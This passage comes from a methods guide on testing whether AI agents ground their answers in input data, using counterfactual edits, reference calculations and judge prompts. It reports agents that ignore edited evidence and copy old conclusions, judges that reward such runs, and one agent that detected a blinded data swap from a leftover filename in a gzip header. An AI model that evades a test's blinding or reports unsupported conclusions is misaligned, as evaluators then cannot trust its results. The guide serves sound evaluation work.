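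Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited one such check in a working system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and should raise an alarm when their similarity falls below 0.60. It accepted every rewrite Frias gave it, including 56 that broke the meaning and 15 that were faithful. The lowest similarity among the 56 was 0.83. In an instruction about patients with chest tightness, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96.

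A stricter cut-off would not have helped, because the broken versions often scored as more similar to the original than the faithful ones. The worst cases were changed quantities and instructions weakened from "must" to "should". In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. This happens because, as the table above shows, people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. In a separate set of texts that Frias built, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements.

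Studies of medical reports find the same pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, had a model rewrite chest X-ray reports so that each new version contained either a clinically serious error or a harmless variation, and clinicians reviewed all 400 pairs. The researchers then scored each pair with standard similarity measures. BLEU and ROUGE-L count shared words and word sequences, while BERTScore matches words by their embeddings. All three run up to 100, and a useful measure would score the serious errors lower:

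| Measure | All pairs: serious | All pairs: harmless | Negation: serious | Negation: harmless | Size or distance: serious | Size or distance: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 83.0 | 24.9 | 91.6 | 49.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | 88.7 | 46.6 | 95.8 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 88.9 | 99.1 | 93.8 |

The gap is partly due to the study's design. Li and colleagues kept plenty of unchanged text around the serious errors but cut much of it from around the harmless variations, which lowers the similarity scores for the harmless variations. The scores for serious errors are more informative on their own than the gap is, since a real report also surrounds a wrong number with correct text. Two reports can be 99% similar even when one contains a wrong measurement, such as an 8 cm mass in place of a 3 cm one, so there is little room to set a similarity cut-off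 that would catch the error.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reports on spinal scans. Reversing a finding and swapping words for synonyms each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Moving a finding to the wrong vertebrae lowered it by 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%. They count changing "bulge" to "protrusion" as a synonym swap but "herniation" to "bulge" as an error, so the distinction between harmless and harmful changes is not always clear, but a reversed finding is an error on any reading.

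The classification in the G1 case depends on 8% being more than 5%. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of comparison in 13 embedding models. Each model was given a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models scored the right answer as more similar to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Some models did better on some formats, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 70% on figures with a percent sign.

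Embeddings do contain some information about negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), reversing a sentence's polarity misled embedding models in only 29% of cases. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best of nine configurations gave the reversal the lower similarity score 79 to 90% of the time. But a tester can't match the word overlap of real reports, and the best cut-off depends on that overlap. When Frias added word overlap to the calculation, accuracy averaged over broken and faithful rewrites was 75% on one set of texts but 53% on a set from a separate authoring session. Frias's audit covers one deployed system and small sets of short instructions labelled by one person, so the exact rates may not carry over to long reports, though the mechanism probably does.

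### Grading against a fixed answer

A language model acting as judge can read negations and numbers, so it should do better than a similarity score. The judge usually also gets the benchmark's answer key. Zhang and Li tested whether the benchmark's own score and two judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, reward an agent for following edited evidence. Each judge received the question, the original key, a shortened transcript and the final answer, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. Zhang and Li did not tell either judge that the data might have changed.

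Their main measure is the flip AUC. Take one run r⁺ that followed a flip and one run r⁻ that did not, and let M be the evaluator's score. Then

flip AUC = Pr[M(r⁺) > M(r⁻)] + ½ Pr[M(r⁺) = M(r⁻)]

This is the probability that the run that follows the flip scores higher than the one that does not, with ties counting as half. A good evaluator gets close to 1, and one whose scores don't depend on the difference gets 0.5.

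The PECAM1 question is an extreme example. After the swap, 5 of the 16 runs answered PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1. The benchmark's answer key was still PECAM1, so the 5 runs got zero and the 11 got full marks. If each of the 5 is compared with each of the 11, the run that followed the evidence scores lower in all 55 comparisons, which gives a flip AUC of 0.

Across the single-cell questions the results were nearly as bad. The table also gives the average change in each evaluator's score after each kind of edit, on a scale from 0 to 1:

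| Evaluator | Change after null edit | Change after withdrawal | Change after flip | Flip AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Opus judge | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT judge | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Opus judge, told to grade grounding | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT judge, told to grade grounding | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The benchmark score changes most after a flip, but in the wrong direction, because an agent loses marks by following the new data. Anyone who looked only at the size of the change might mistake the benchmark for the most responsive evaluator. A check for visible change is therefore as misleading for an evaluator as it is for an agent.

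Agreement between judges can also give false assurance. The Opus and GPT judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, which would normally be good evidence of reliability, but both judges gave higher scores to the runs that ignored the flip.

Nobody told the evaluators in this test about the edits, and an old answer key is wrong for new data. That makes the test unfair for an exact-match score, but the tester can replace the key. Replacing it may not be enough for a model judge, which has prior knowledge of its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference supplied. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 27 points on one set of questions and by 49 on another. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference.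 GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every set, so this may be mostly a problem with older or weaker judges, but it is worth testing a judge for it before relying on its grades.

Zhang and Li kept the key unchanged but changed the judges' instructions. They told the judges to give an answer a low score if the agent's own analysis did not support it, even if it matched the reference. This is "grade grounding" in the table. The flip AUC rose to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, with little extra instability after null edits.

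The repair worked less well when the edit removed evidence. In one question, the edit removed all cells from teeth with deep decay, and the agent had to say which gene was more active in them. Agents on three scaffolds stated that the deep-decay sample was missing, but all gave the original answer, VCAM1, from general knowledge. All three received full marks on the benchmark and 7 out of 10 from the standard Opus judge. Under the new prompt they received 3 out of 10, which is an improvement but still gives some credit for a comparison that was impossible with the edited data. A flip AUC of 0.73 is also equivalent to ordering roughly one pair in four wrongly. Zhang and Li could tell that the new prompt was better only because they had runs on edited data to test it with.

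The agents' own reports were more informative than the standard judges. In runs that followed a flip, agents claimed full support from the data 84% of the time, compared with 13% in runs that kept the original answer. Asking agents whether the data support their answer is therefore an easy and useful addition to any test, at least while the agent has nothing to gain from its reply.

### Partial credit for acknowledging a change

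Graders often give partial credit because pass or fail seems too harsh. Turk, for example, gives half a mark for acknowledging the removed surgery without changing the advice.

Such a rule also gives credit for merely repeating the edit. A model that wrote "resection no longer documented" every time but never altered a treatment would average 0.5 on these edits, while the best of Turk's six real models averaged 0.172 on surgery edits as a whole. It would also outrank a model that updated its advice correctly in 40% of cases and missed the edit in the rest, which would score 0.4. An average of 0.5 could equally come from a model that gets half the cases fully right. Reporting the three outcomes as separate counts avoids this confusion and requires no extra grading, because the grader has already assigned them. Acknowledgements can then be reported without making up for advice that should have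 changed.

### What surface checks are good for

Surface checks are still useful because they take a fraction of a second, need no expert and give the same result every time. They also catch an output that ignores the edit entirely, such as a report that still has c.412C>T when the file now contains c.703G>A. This kind of failure may well be common. Turk's models scored 0 on between 41% and 60% of pairs, more often than they earned half marks. A zero does not mean that the two answers were identical word for word, so a general measure of text difference could still miss many of these cases. A search for the name of a drug that should no longer appear would catch more of them.

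Such a search can even catch shallow sensitivity if the tester works out beforehand which details depend on the input. In the G1 case, "block 138", "0 of 120,400" and "PVS1" should all disappear after the switch to the common variant, but all three are still in the shallow report, where a script could find them. The script would also wrongly flag phrases such as "PVS1 does not apply", so a person should read the matches.

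## List the steps that ought to change

The tester can work out beforehand which details depend on an edited one by drawing the analysis as a dependency graph. The nodes are the inputs, intermediate results and conclusions, and an arrow connects each node to any node the analysis produces from it. The graph should describe a correct analysis rather than what a particular agent did. An agent that fills in a boilerplate report never uses the population table, so a graph of its run would have no arrow from the table to the classification. A tester who relied on that graph wouldn't expect the classification to change when the table was edited, and would miss the failure the test is meant to find.

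For the genetic report, the arrows fit in a table:

| Claim | Comes directly from |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample | sample name in the patient's file |
| 2. Variant | variant in the patient's file |
| 3. Effect on protein | variant, gene sequence |
| 4. Frequency | variant, population table |
| 5. Criteria met | claims 3 and 4, rulebook |
| 6. Classification | claim 5, rulebook |
| 7. Follow-up | claim 6 |
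| 8. Relatives | claim 6 |
| 9. Coverage | coverage figure in the patient's file |
| 10. Reference genome | settings in the patient's file |

An edit can affect every claim that uses the edited detail, every claim that uses one of those claims, and so on until there are no new claims to list. Editing the variant can affect claims 2, 3 and 4 directly, then 5, then 6, and finally 7 and 8. Editing the sample name can affect only claim 1.

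Some arrows are easy to miss because they represent a decision rather than a value. For example, if an analysis drops samples that fail a quality check, everything computed from the remaining samples depends on that check. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow, because an unnecessary arrow adds one recalculation, while a missing one leads the tester to expect a claim to stay the same and accept an outdated value.

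### Reachable claims may stay the same

Switching to the other rare variant edits the same node as switching to the common one, so both edits reach the same seven claims. But the first should change only three of them, while the second should change all seven. The graph shows only which claims may change, so the tester has to recompute the correct result for each reachable claim.

The main step for the rare variant, c.655C>T, is working out where the protein now ends. Three DNA letters code for one amino acid, so position 655 falls in the code for amino acid 219 (655 ÷ 3, rounded up). That is far from the end of the protein, so PVS1 still applies, along with PM2, and claims 5 to 8 stay the same.

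Another variant that cuts the protein short could have given a different result. *Recommendations for interpreting the loss of function PVS1 ACMG/AMP variant criterion* (Abou Tayoun, Pesaran and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single strength of PVS1 with a decision tree. Cells usually destroy the genetic message for a shortened protein, but not when the cut falls near the end of the gene. In that case, if nobody knows whether the missing end matters, PVS1 drops to "strong" when the variant removes more than 10% of the protein and to "moderate" when it removes less. Under the 2015 combination rules, a strong criterion plus PM2 still gives "likely pathogenic", while a moderate one plus PM2 gives only "uncertain significance". So moving the cut to block 570 could change the classification, although moving it to block 219 does not.

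Real variants can also keep the same class when their evidence changes. *Improving genetic diagnosis by disease-specific, ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines for hearing loss* reports 17 variants that lost one criterion when stricter guidelines replaced the 2015 ones. Only three dropped from "likely pathogenic" to "uncertain significance" as a result. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* adds up evidence in points, and two of its variants that cut the protein short score 13 and 10. Both are pathogenic, so swapping one for the other would change the evidence but not the class.

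### The list for the three edits

The tester can now write the expected-change list, which sorts claims into those that must change, those that must stay the same and those that may do either. It should exist before the runs, so that the results cannot influence it. The list should include the new value for each claim that must change, because a report can change and still be wrong, as when it moves from "likely pathogenic" to "uncertain significance" after the switch to the common variant.

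| Claim | Sample renamed | Other rare variant | Common variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | change: S-377 | stay | stay |
| 2. Variant | stay | change: c.655C>T | change: c.703G>A |
| 3. Effect on protein | stay | change: cut short at block 219 | change: one block swapped at 235 |
| 4. Frequency | stay | change: 0 of 118,900 copies | change: 8% of copies |
| 5. Criteria met | stay | stay | change: BA1 |
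| 6. Classification | stay | stay | change: benign |
| 7. Follow-up | stay | stay | change: none |
| 8. Relatives | stay | stay | change: no reason to test |
| 9. Coverage | stay | stay | stay |
| 10. Reference genome | stay | stay | stay |
| Laboratory method for confirming the variant, if named | either | either | change: none |
| Agent's confidence, if stated | either | either | either |

None of the original ten claims belongs in the "may do either" class, because the patient's file and the reference folder settle them all. Agents often add other claims, and the last two rows are typical examples. A claim belongs in this class when several answers are equally good or when the tester cannot work out the right one. It then counts neither for nor against the agent. The tester should keep the class small, because if every difficult claim goes into it, only the echoes are left to test.

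The right class can also depend on how much detail the agent gives. After the switch to the other rare variant, "0 of 120,400 copies" must change, but "absent from the population table" remains correct.

### Reach, alter, propagate, observe

Software testers have the related problem of predicting when a fault in a program will lead to a visibly wrong output. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, broke this down into three probabilities: that the program executes the faulty part (execution), that this part alters the program's data (infection), and that the altered data affect the output (propagation). Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain how to estimate the probability of propagation. The tester pauses the program, puts a random value into a variable and lets the program continue. If the output differs in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3.

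Li and Offutt later added a fourth condition, that the test must check the part of the output that is wrong. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives the example of a program that charges a customer for a month's subscription but, because of a fault, marks the membership inactive. The test checks only the payment, so it passes.

All four conditions have a counterpart in an agent's analysis, here after the switch to the common variant:

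| Condition | In a program | In the genetic report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | the program executes the faulty line | the agent reads c.703G>A in the file | the agent never opens the file |
| Alter | a stored value changes | the frequency goes from 0 to 8% | the agent writes the old frequency without looking it up |
| Propagate | the changed value affects the output | the criteria, classification and advice change | the agent finds 8% and still applies PM2 |
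| Observe | the test checks the affected output | the tester checks the classification | the tester checks only the variant's name |

The comparison is imperfect because a fault makes the output wrong, whereas a flip edit changes which output is right. An agent can also write a classification without computing it, which a program cannot do with its output. An echo appears in the report after meeting only the first of the three conditions.

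Du and colleagues measured these stages in 1.1 million test runs of ten open-source projects, using more than 43,000 artificial faults. Depending on the project, executing the fault altered the program's data in 64 to 94% of cases, and the alteration then lasted until the end of the test in 85 to 93%. The tests still often missed it, and checking the altered data could have caught between 18.5% and 89.4% of the undetected faults. The rates for agents will differ, but the tester has the same reason to check every claim the edit should affect.

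It also helps to check intermediate results, because a later step can erase a difference. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that should compute x + 2 but computes 3x, and then keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For x = 5, the correct program gets 7 and the faulty one 15, but both leave a remainder of 3. With real faults, the rate of such disappearances was negligible in tests of single functions but 11.4% in tests of a whole system, which are closer to checking only an agent's finished report.

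Voas and Miller warn that steps with many possible inputs and few possible outputs are especially likely to hide faults. Classification is such a step, since it reduces all the evidence on a variant to one of five classes. They recommend that these steps return more of their internal data. For an agent, this means asking for the protein effect, the frequency and the criteria as well as the classification. After the switch to the other rare variant, a careful agent and one that ignored the edit would both write "likely pathogenic", and only their intermediate claims would differ.

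### Graphs from code and logs

When a correct analysis exists as a script, software can draw much of the graph. Program slicing finds the statements that can affect a given value, and forward slicing finds those the value can affect. A forward slice from the line that reads the variant would include the protein calculation, the frequency lookup and everything built on them. Static slicing uses the code alone and covers every path the program might take. Dynamic slicing, which dates from 1988, follows one actual run. On the original G1 file, it could leave out the code that handles common variants, because that code never ran. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) identifies the overhead of recording runs as a central difficulty, though this probably matters less for a short analysis script.

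Provenance records can do the same job for an analysis spread over several programs. They log which process used which data and what it produced. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, has separate node types for data, processes, and the people or software responsible. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI agents' prompts, responses and tool calls, so that a user can ask which later outputs a given interaction affected. Its example is metal 3D printing in which a language model picks the control settings for each layer, and each decision feeds into the next. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that provenance should also include a model's decisions about which path to take, because an ordinary record of data passing between tasks does not explain them.

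Neither method can follow the reasoning inside a model. A log, like a transcript, records what the model received but not whether the model used it. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) therefore labels each arrow by the evidence for it. An observed arrow means only that the log shows access to the same file or database row, a declared arrow comes from extra logging, and an inferred arrow rests on an assumption.

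The crudest assumption is that every step used all the earlier ones. In the genetic report, this would make the reference genome depend on the variant merely because the agent wrote down the genome after the variant. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses this assumption in its formal model, but its software logs narrower links, such as links from a reasoning step to the observations it mentions.

Zhao also tested whether the arrows recovered from logs help predict which runs will fail. In six collections of agent runs, rewiring the arrows to different earlier steps made no reliable difference to the predictions. The rewiring could not change two of the four features in the test, so this is weak evidence that the arrows are uninformative. Still, a tester should treat arrows from a log as a draft and check them against what the task requires.

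### Writing the list without domain expertise

A tester who knows no genetics can fill in much of the list, because many of the steps follow fixed rules. The tester can locate the protein block with one division, look up the frequency in a table, and check BA1 by comparing the frequency with 5%. For the classification, *NMPhenogen* describes an online questionnaire that takes the user through the evidence and applies the ACMG combination rules.

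However, the calculator has to match the rulebook in the folder. In the points system, a very strong criterion is worth 8 points and a moderate one 2, and *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (2026) gives 10 points as the threshold for "pathogenic". The original G1 variant scores exactly 10, so a tester who used a points calculator would get "pathogenic" where the 2015 rules give "likely pathogenic", and would mark correct reports as wrong.

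For steps that need judgement, the tester can ask a specialist once, preferably for rules rather than answers. The rules should cover which claims depend on the variant, how to recompute each one, and which edits need a fresh opinion, such as a cut near the end of the gene. The tester can then reuse the specialist's rules for other variants in G1 as long as the rulebook stays the same.

Failing that, the tester can ask the agent to name the inputs and earlier claims behind each of its claims. The tester should ask before the edit, because afterwards the agent could say that whatever changed ought to have changed. An agent that classifies from memory may leave out the population table, so the tester should compare its answer with those of other agents or with the rulebook.

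The agent's account may also be a rationalisation. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests such accounts by giving a model's written steps, without the original problem, to a second model with calculation tools. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, the steps were enough to recover 95% of its correct answers on a set of maths problems, but only 39% on questions that draw on several documents. Recovering an answer shows only that the steps lead to it, not that the first model followed them.

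### Agents that link conclusions to evidence

Some recent agents record these dependencies as they work. *LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches large document collections. It keeps statements from the documents and its own conclusions in separate stores, and links each conclusion to its evidence. If a document changes, the tester can follow the links from its statements to the conclusions that need rechecking.

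When the agent corrects or withdraws a statement, though, the conclusions don't update automatically, and the model has to revise whatever cites that statement. The software checks that the final answer refers only to statements still in force, but the model has to judge whether they support the answer. The mechanism that develops evidence and conclusions together seems to help. Without it, accuracy fell from 60% to 55% on one set of questions about Treasury documents and from 61% to 52% on a harder set.

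*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) pairs each claim with the sentences the agent cites for it. The software rejects citations of sentences the agent has not read, but it does not check that a cited sentence supports the claim. The last step is a fresh call to the model that receives only the question and the collected sentences, not the stored claims. The claims can therefore affect the final answer only by influencing what the agent reads, so a diagram of the steps would be wrong to include an arrow directly from the claims to the answer.

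A declared dependency may therefore not be real. The G1 agent could cite the 8% frequency next to "likely pathogenic" without using it, or rely on prior knowledge that it never cites. Only paired runs can show whether the classification depends on the frequency.

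## Make an edit whose correct effect is known

Paired runs are informative only if the tester knows how the two results should differ. Testers can often know this even when nobody knows the right answer to either run. Software testers use a method based on this, called metamorphic testing.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network. In a large network, no one can easily confirm that a route of length p is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from y back to x must also have length p. If the route passes through a point v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. A program that breaks either rule has a fault, although one that obeys both may still be wrong.

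Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Zhang and Li use one in a problem about how a DNA variant affects a gene's activity. In its simplest form, the analysis fits y = α + βg. Here y is the gene's activity, g is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a donor has of one version of the DNA, and β is the effect of each copy. The edit replaces every g with g′ = 2 − g, which counts copies of the other version instead. Since

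α + βg = (α + 2β) − βg′

the estimated effect must change from β to −β. The tester can check this without knowing β.

### No change, or one particular change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied these relations to language models with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the output. For example, if the task is to judge the mood of a tweet about an airline, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should not affect the judgement. Its directional expectation tests make an edit that should change the output in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet, for example, should not make the judgement more positive. Google's commercial service at the time failed 21% of the tests that changed a location and 35% of those that added a negative phrase.

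The rule about "You are lame." is too weak to detect shallow sensitivity, because a model that ignores the added sentence still satisfies it. CheckList also has some stricter rules that specify the new answer. For example, the tester changes the country in one of two questions that mean the same thing, and the model should then classify them as different questions.

Contrast sets mostly use edits of this stricter kind. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items, usually ones that changed the right answer. For example, if a caption correctly describes two dogs facing each other, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. On ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every item in a set right. The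 same rule is useful for testing agents, because an agent that calls every variant benign would pass a test that used only the common variant.

### Many violations come from faulty edits

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the largest study of this method on language models, shows how much the results depend on the edit. The researchers searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations, which are rules for how the output should respond to an edit. The most common type requires an equivalent output. They automated 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models. On average, the outputs broke the relation in 18% of tests.

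The researchers then inspected a sample of 937 violations by hand (967 elsewhere in the paper) and judged about 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. For instance, one relation assumes that a misspelling doesn't change a question's meaning, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either.

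Repeating the test does not expose a faulty edit. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times. Among the violations they inspected, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. A faulty edit is the same in every run, so its effects can look more reliable than a real finding. The tester therefore has to check the edit before running any agents.

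### Why a new sample name is not enough

Renaming the sample from S-104 to S-377 is easy to do and check, but on its own it cannot reveal shallow sensitivity, because the only correct change to the report is the new name. An agent that redoes the entire analysis would produce the same ten correct claims as an agent that pastes the new name into an old report.

Switching to the other rare variant is more useful, because a shallow report would get claims 3 and 4 wrong. Only the flip to the common variant tests whether the change affects the classification and the advice. Null edits are still needed as a control, because an agent that changes its conclusion after a renaming might also have changed it for no good reason after a flip.

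Whether an edit is null depends on the question as well as the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) lists randomly reassigning column names among the edits that leave the signal in a dataset unchanged. That makes sense if the question is whether the columns together predict some outcome. But swapping the names of PECAM1 and PAX7 has the same effect as swapping their values in every cell, which changes the answer if the question is which gene marks the cells lining blood vessels.

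### The procedure

1. Choose a detail that the conclusion depends on through at least one step of analysis.
2. Define a reference calculation, a fixed set of steps that gives the correct result for any version of the files.
3. Write down the result expected from each version. For a report with several claims, this is the expected-change list.
4. Make a null, a withdrawal and a flip version.
5. Run the reference calculation on every version, including the original.
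6. Remove all other differences between the versions.

For the genetic report, the reference calculation is a short script that reads the variant, works out its effect on the protein, looks up its frequency and applies the rules in the folder. It should return "likely pathogenic" for the original and both null versions, "benign" for the flip, and an error for the withdrawal version, which has no variant to look up.

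For the PECAM1 question, Zhang and Li calculated a score for each of the four genes on offer:

d(gene) = mean activity in endothelial cells − mean activity in all other cells

The supported answer is the gene with the highest score. Shuffling the cells leaves every score unchanged. Swapping the two genes gives PAX7 the score that PECAM1 had, and deleting PECAM1 leaves no score for it at all. Zhang and Li chose the calculation before the runs and repeated it on every file. They used similar operations for their other questions:

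| Question | Typical withdrawal edit | Typical flip edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which gene marks a cell type? | delete the marker gene | swap its values with those of another gene on the list |
| Which cells is a gene most active in? | delete the gene | exchange its activity between two cell types |
| Which gene is more active in a disease? | remove one of the groups under comparison | swap the gene with another on the list |
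| Which cell type is most common? | make the candidates equally common | remove many cells of the most common type |
| How does the mix of cells differ between conditions? | remove one of the conditions | remove many cells of certain types |

It is worth running the calculation on the original files even when a benchmark supplies the answers, because the files may not support them. Zhang and Li dropped four questions that show this. In one, two cell types tied for the highest activity of the gene ACE2. In another, the gene APOA4 was missing from the files. In the other two, a different gene fitted the question better than the official answer did. An agent that follows the data would be marked wrong on the original version of such a question, and the tester would then misread the results after the edit.

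A reference calculation confirms what the data support under one method, so the tester still has to check whether a competent analyst could reasonably choose another. Of the two questions that had a second defensible analysis, one depended on a patient's disease activity, which the file recorded in several columns. The other depended on whether to count "progenitor" cells as part of a related cell type.

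This level of checking limits what one can test. Few of BAISBench's questions had a suitable statistic, and only four of GeneBench-Pro's ten public problems allowed an edit with an exactly known effect. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a general relation, such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer", takes effort only once and can then generate millions of tests. Zhang and Li, by contrast, built and verified each version by hand. For testing whether an agent uses evidence, a few dozen verified edits are probably more useful than thousands of unchecked ones, because each false alarm looks exactly like the failure the tester is looking for.

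### Traces of the original

While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent discovered a swap from the file's earlier name, which was stored in its gzip compression header. The data files also came with ready-made summaries for each gene, which would still have shown the original pattern after an edit.

Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed the summaries, set the timestamps to zero and wrote each file in the same format. Otherwise, the agent could have told an edited file from an untouched one by its format, and a difference between the runs might have come from the missing summaries rather than from the edit. They also applied each gene edit to every copy of the measurements in the file, including the raw counts, because an agent could have analysed any of them.

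Ready-made results raise a similar problem in the genetic report. Suppose the patient's file lists both the variant and its effect, "protein cut short at block 138". If the tester edits only the variant, the file contradicts itself. If the tester updates both, the agent can copy the new effect into claim 3. The best solution is to delete the effect from all versions, so that the agent has to work it out.

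Keeping everything else equal does not always mean changing as little text as possible. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, give a more precise rule, based on a model of what causes what. When the editor sets a variable A to a new value a′, every variable V that is neither A nor an effect of A keeps its value:

V after setting A = a′ is the same as V before

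Facts that do follow from A may have to change with it. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies this idea to hospital monitoring data. A patient has only one heart rate, so an edit to it changes the timing of the heart's electrical signal, the optical pulse signal and the blood pressure signal by the same factor. Changing only one of these signals would describe an impossible patient. Someone editing a medical record should likewise update every entry that would be different if the new fact were true, but leave the conclusion under test to the agent.

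### What went wrong in the cancer records

Turk's edits to cancer records show how hard it is to make such an edit in ordinary text. Turk wrote 12 rules, each specifying which records it applied to, what text to change, how the edit should affect the recommendations and how to score them. Software applied the rules by matching patterns in the text, producing 862 record-rule pairs.

In 73 of the 862, the edit changed nothing because the pattern did not match the record. All 73 were meant to delete biomarker results, and they made up almost half of the 153 deletions. Turk left them out of the scoring. If they had been included, a model that gave the same sensible advice for two identical records would have scored 0 for ignoring the evidence. Comparing the two files catches this error, but not an edit that changes the words without changing their meaning.

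Other edits changed a fact in one place but left it unchanged elsewhere in the record. In Turk's example, a rule deletes the entry for an operation, but later notes still describe the patient as "post-op". A rule that replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" can fail in the same way, because the record may also say "HER2 amplified" or list earlier treatment with trastuzumab, a drug for HER2-positive tumours. A model could reasonably treat the edited line as a typing error and keep its advice. Turk acknowledges the problem but did not count how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much it lowered the scores.

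Some edits made the record medically incoherent. The three medical professionals rescored a sample that included 49 surgery edits, and at least one of them flagged 29 of the 49. In a typical case, the edit added curative surgery to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that rightly refused to change its advice scored 0 under Turk's rule. When Turk removed the flagged cases, the scores stayed the same or fell for five of the six models, so incoherence is probably not the main reason for the low scores. But only 20 cases remained, one to five per model, which is too few to be confident. Turk plans to stop the rule from adding such surgery to the charts of patients with metastatic cancer, and to give half a mark to a model that explains why the record makes no sense.

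### Checking an edit to text

A tester can find many of these faults before running the agent. *MemDoctor* (2026), which studies errors in agents' stored memories, accepts an edit only if it passes several checks. Before the edit, the relevant records alone must be enough to answer the question. Afterwards, they must either no longer be enough or lead to the planted value. Other questions that depend on the same records should still have the same answers. The software then repeats the question using the edited records and the rest of the retrieved material. If the answer is unchanged, another copy of the fact has survived, and the software flags the edit as redundant. *MemDoctor* found that errors rarely changed the answer when such copies existed.

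For a cancer record, the equivalent check is to give someone the whole edited chart and ask whether the patient has had surgery. If they still say yes, the deletion is incomplete. The same reader can also say whether the chart describes a patient who could exist.

Some researchers use a second model to check the edit. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which tests systems that match patients to clinical trials, one model edits the patient's chart and another checks that the edit makes the intended change, leaves unrelated facts alone and makes clinical sense. *AgentPerturb* (2026) also checks whether the edit requires a new answer key, and it regenerates any edit that fails. A model can check thousands of records, but it may misread a chart in the same way as the agent under test. A specialist should review at least a sample, and a reference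 calculation is better where one exists.

Whoever makes the edits should not see the agent's results while editing. Gardner and colleagues warn that looking at a model's outputs biases the edits towards that model's peculiarities. The trial-matching study hides the system's verdict from the editor to prevent this, but the editor still receives the reasons for rejecting the patient, which largely reveal the verdict.

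### Fixing the expectations in advance

Turk wrote down the expected changes before evaluating any model, and Zhang and Li did the same with their reference calculations. This guards against bias from the tester. If an agent keeps "likely pathogenic" after the switch to the common variant and gives a fluent explanation, a tester who had not already written "benign" might be persuaded. It would also be tempting to change the scoring rule after seeing the results, or to report only the kinds of edit that produced a striking failure.

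An expectation written down early can still be wrong. Turk wrote the catalogue alone, and no oncologist had vetted it. The plan included from the start the rule that added curative surgery to the charts of patients with metastatic cancer. A fixed scoring rule also can't distinguish a model that missed the edit from one that noticed it and rejected it for good reason, unless the rule provides for both cases.

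If the tester finds a fault in an edit only after the runs, keeping the edit counts good answers as failures, but dropping it lets the results influence which cases remain. Turk kept the original rule and reported how many edits the reviewers had flagged. It is better to have the edited files reviewed before any agent sees them, and to decide then how to handle faulty edits found later. If the tester does exclude some after the runs, the reason should come from the input files alone, and the report should give the results both with and without them.

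## Repeat the runs to measure chance variation

Running the agent once on the original file and once on the flip proves little, because the same agent can answer the same file differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent classifies the original G1 variant as "likely pathogenic" in 70% of runs and as "of uncertain significance" in the other 30%. Two runs on the identical file then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so a tester will often see a change that the edit did not cause. A single pair can also miss a real effect, since an agent that follows the flip half the time will look unresponsive in half of such tests.

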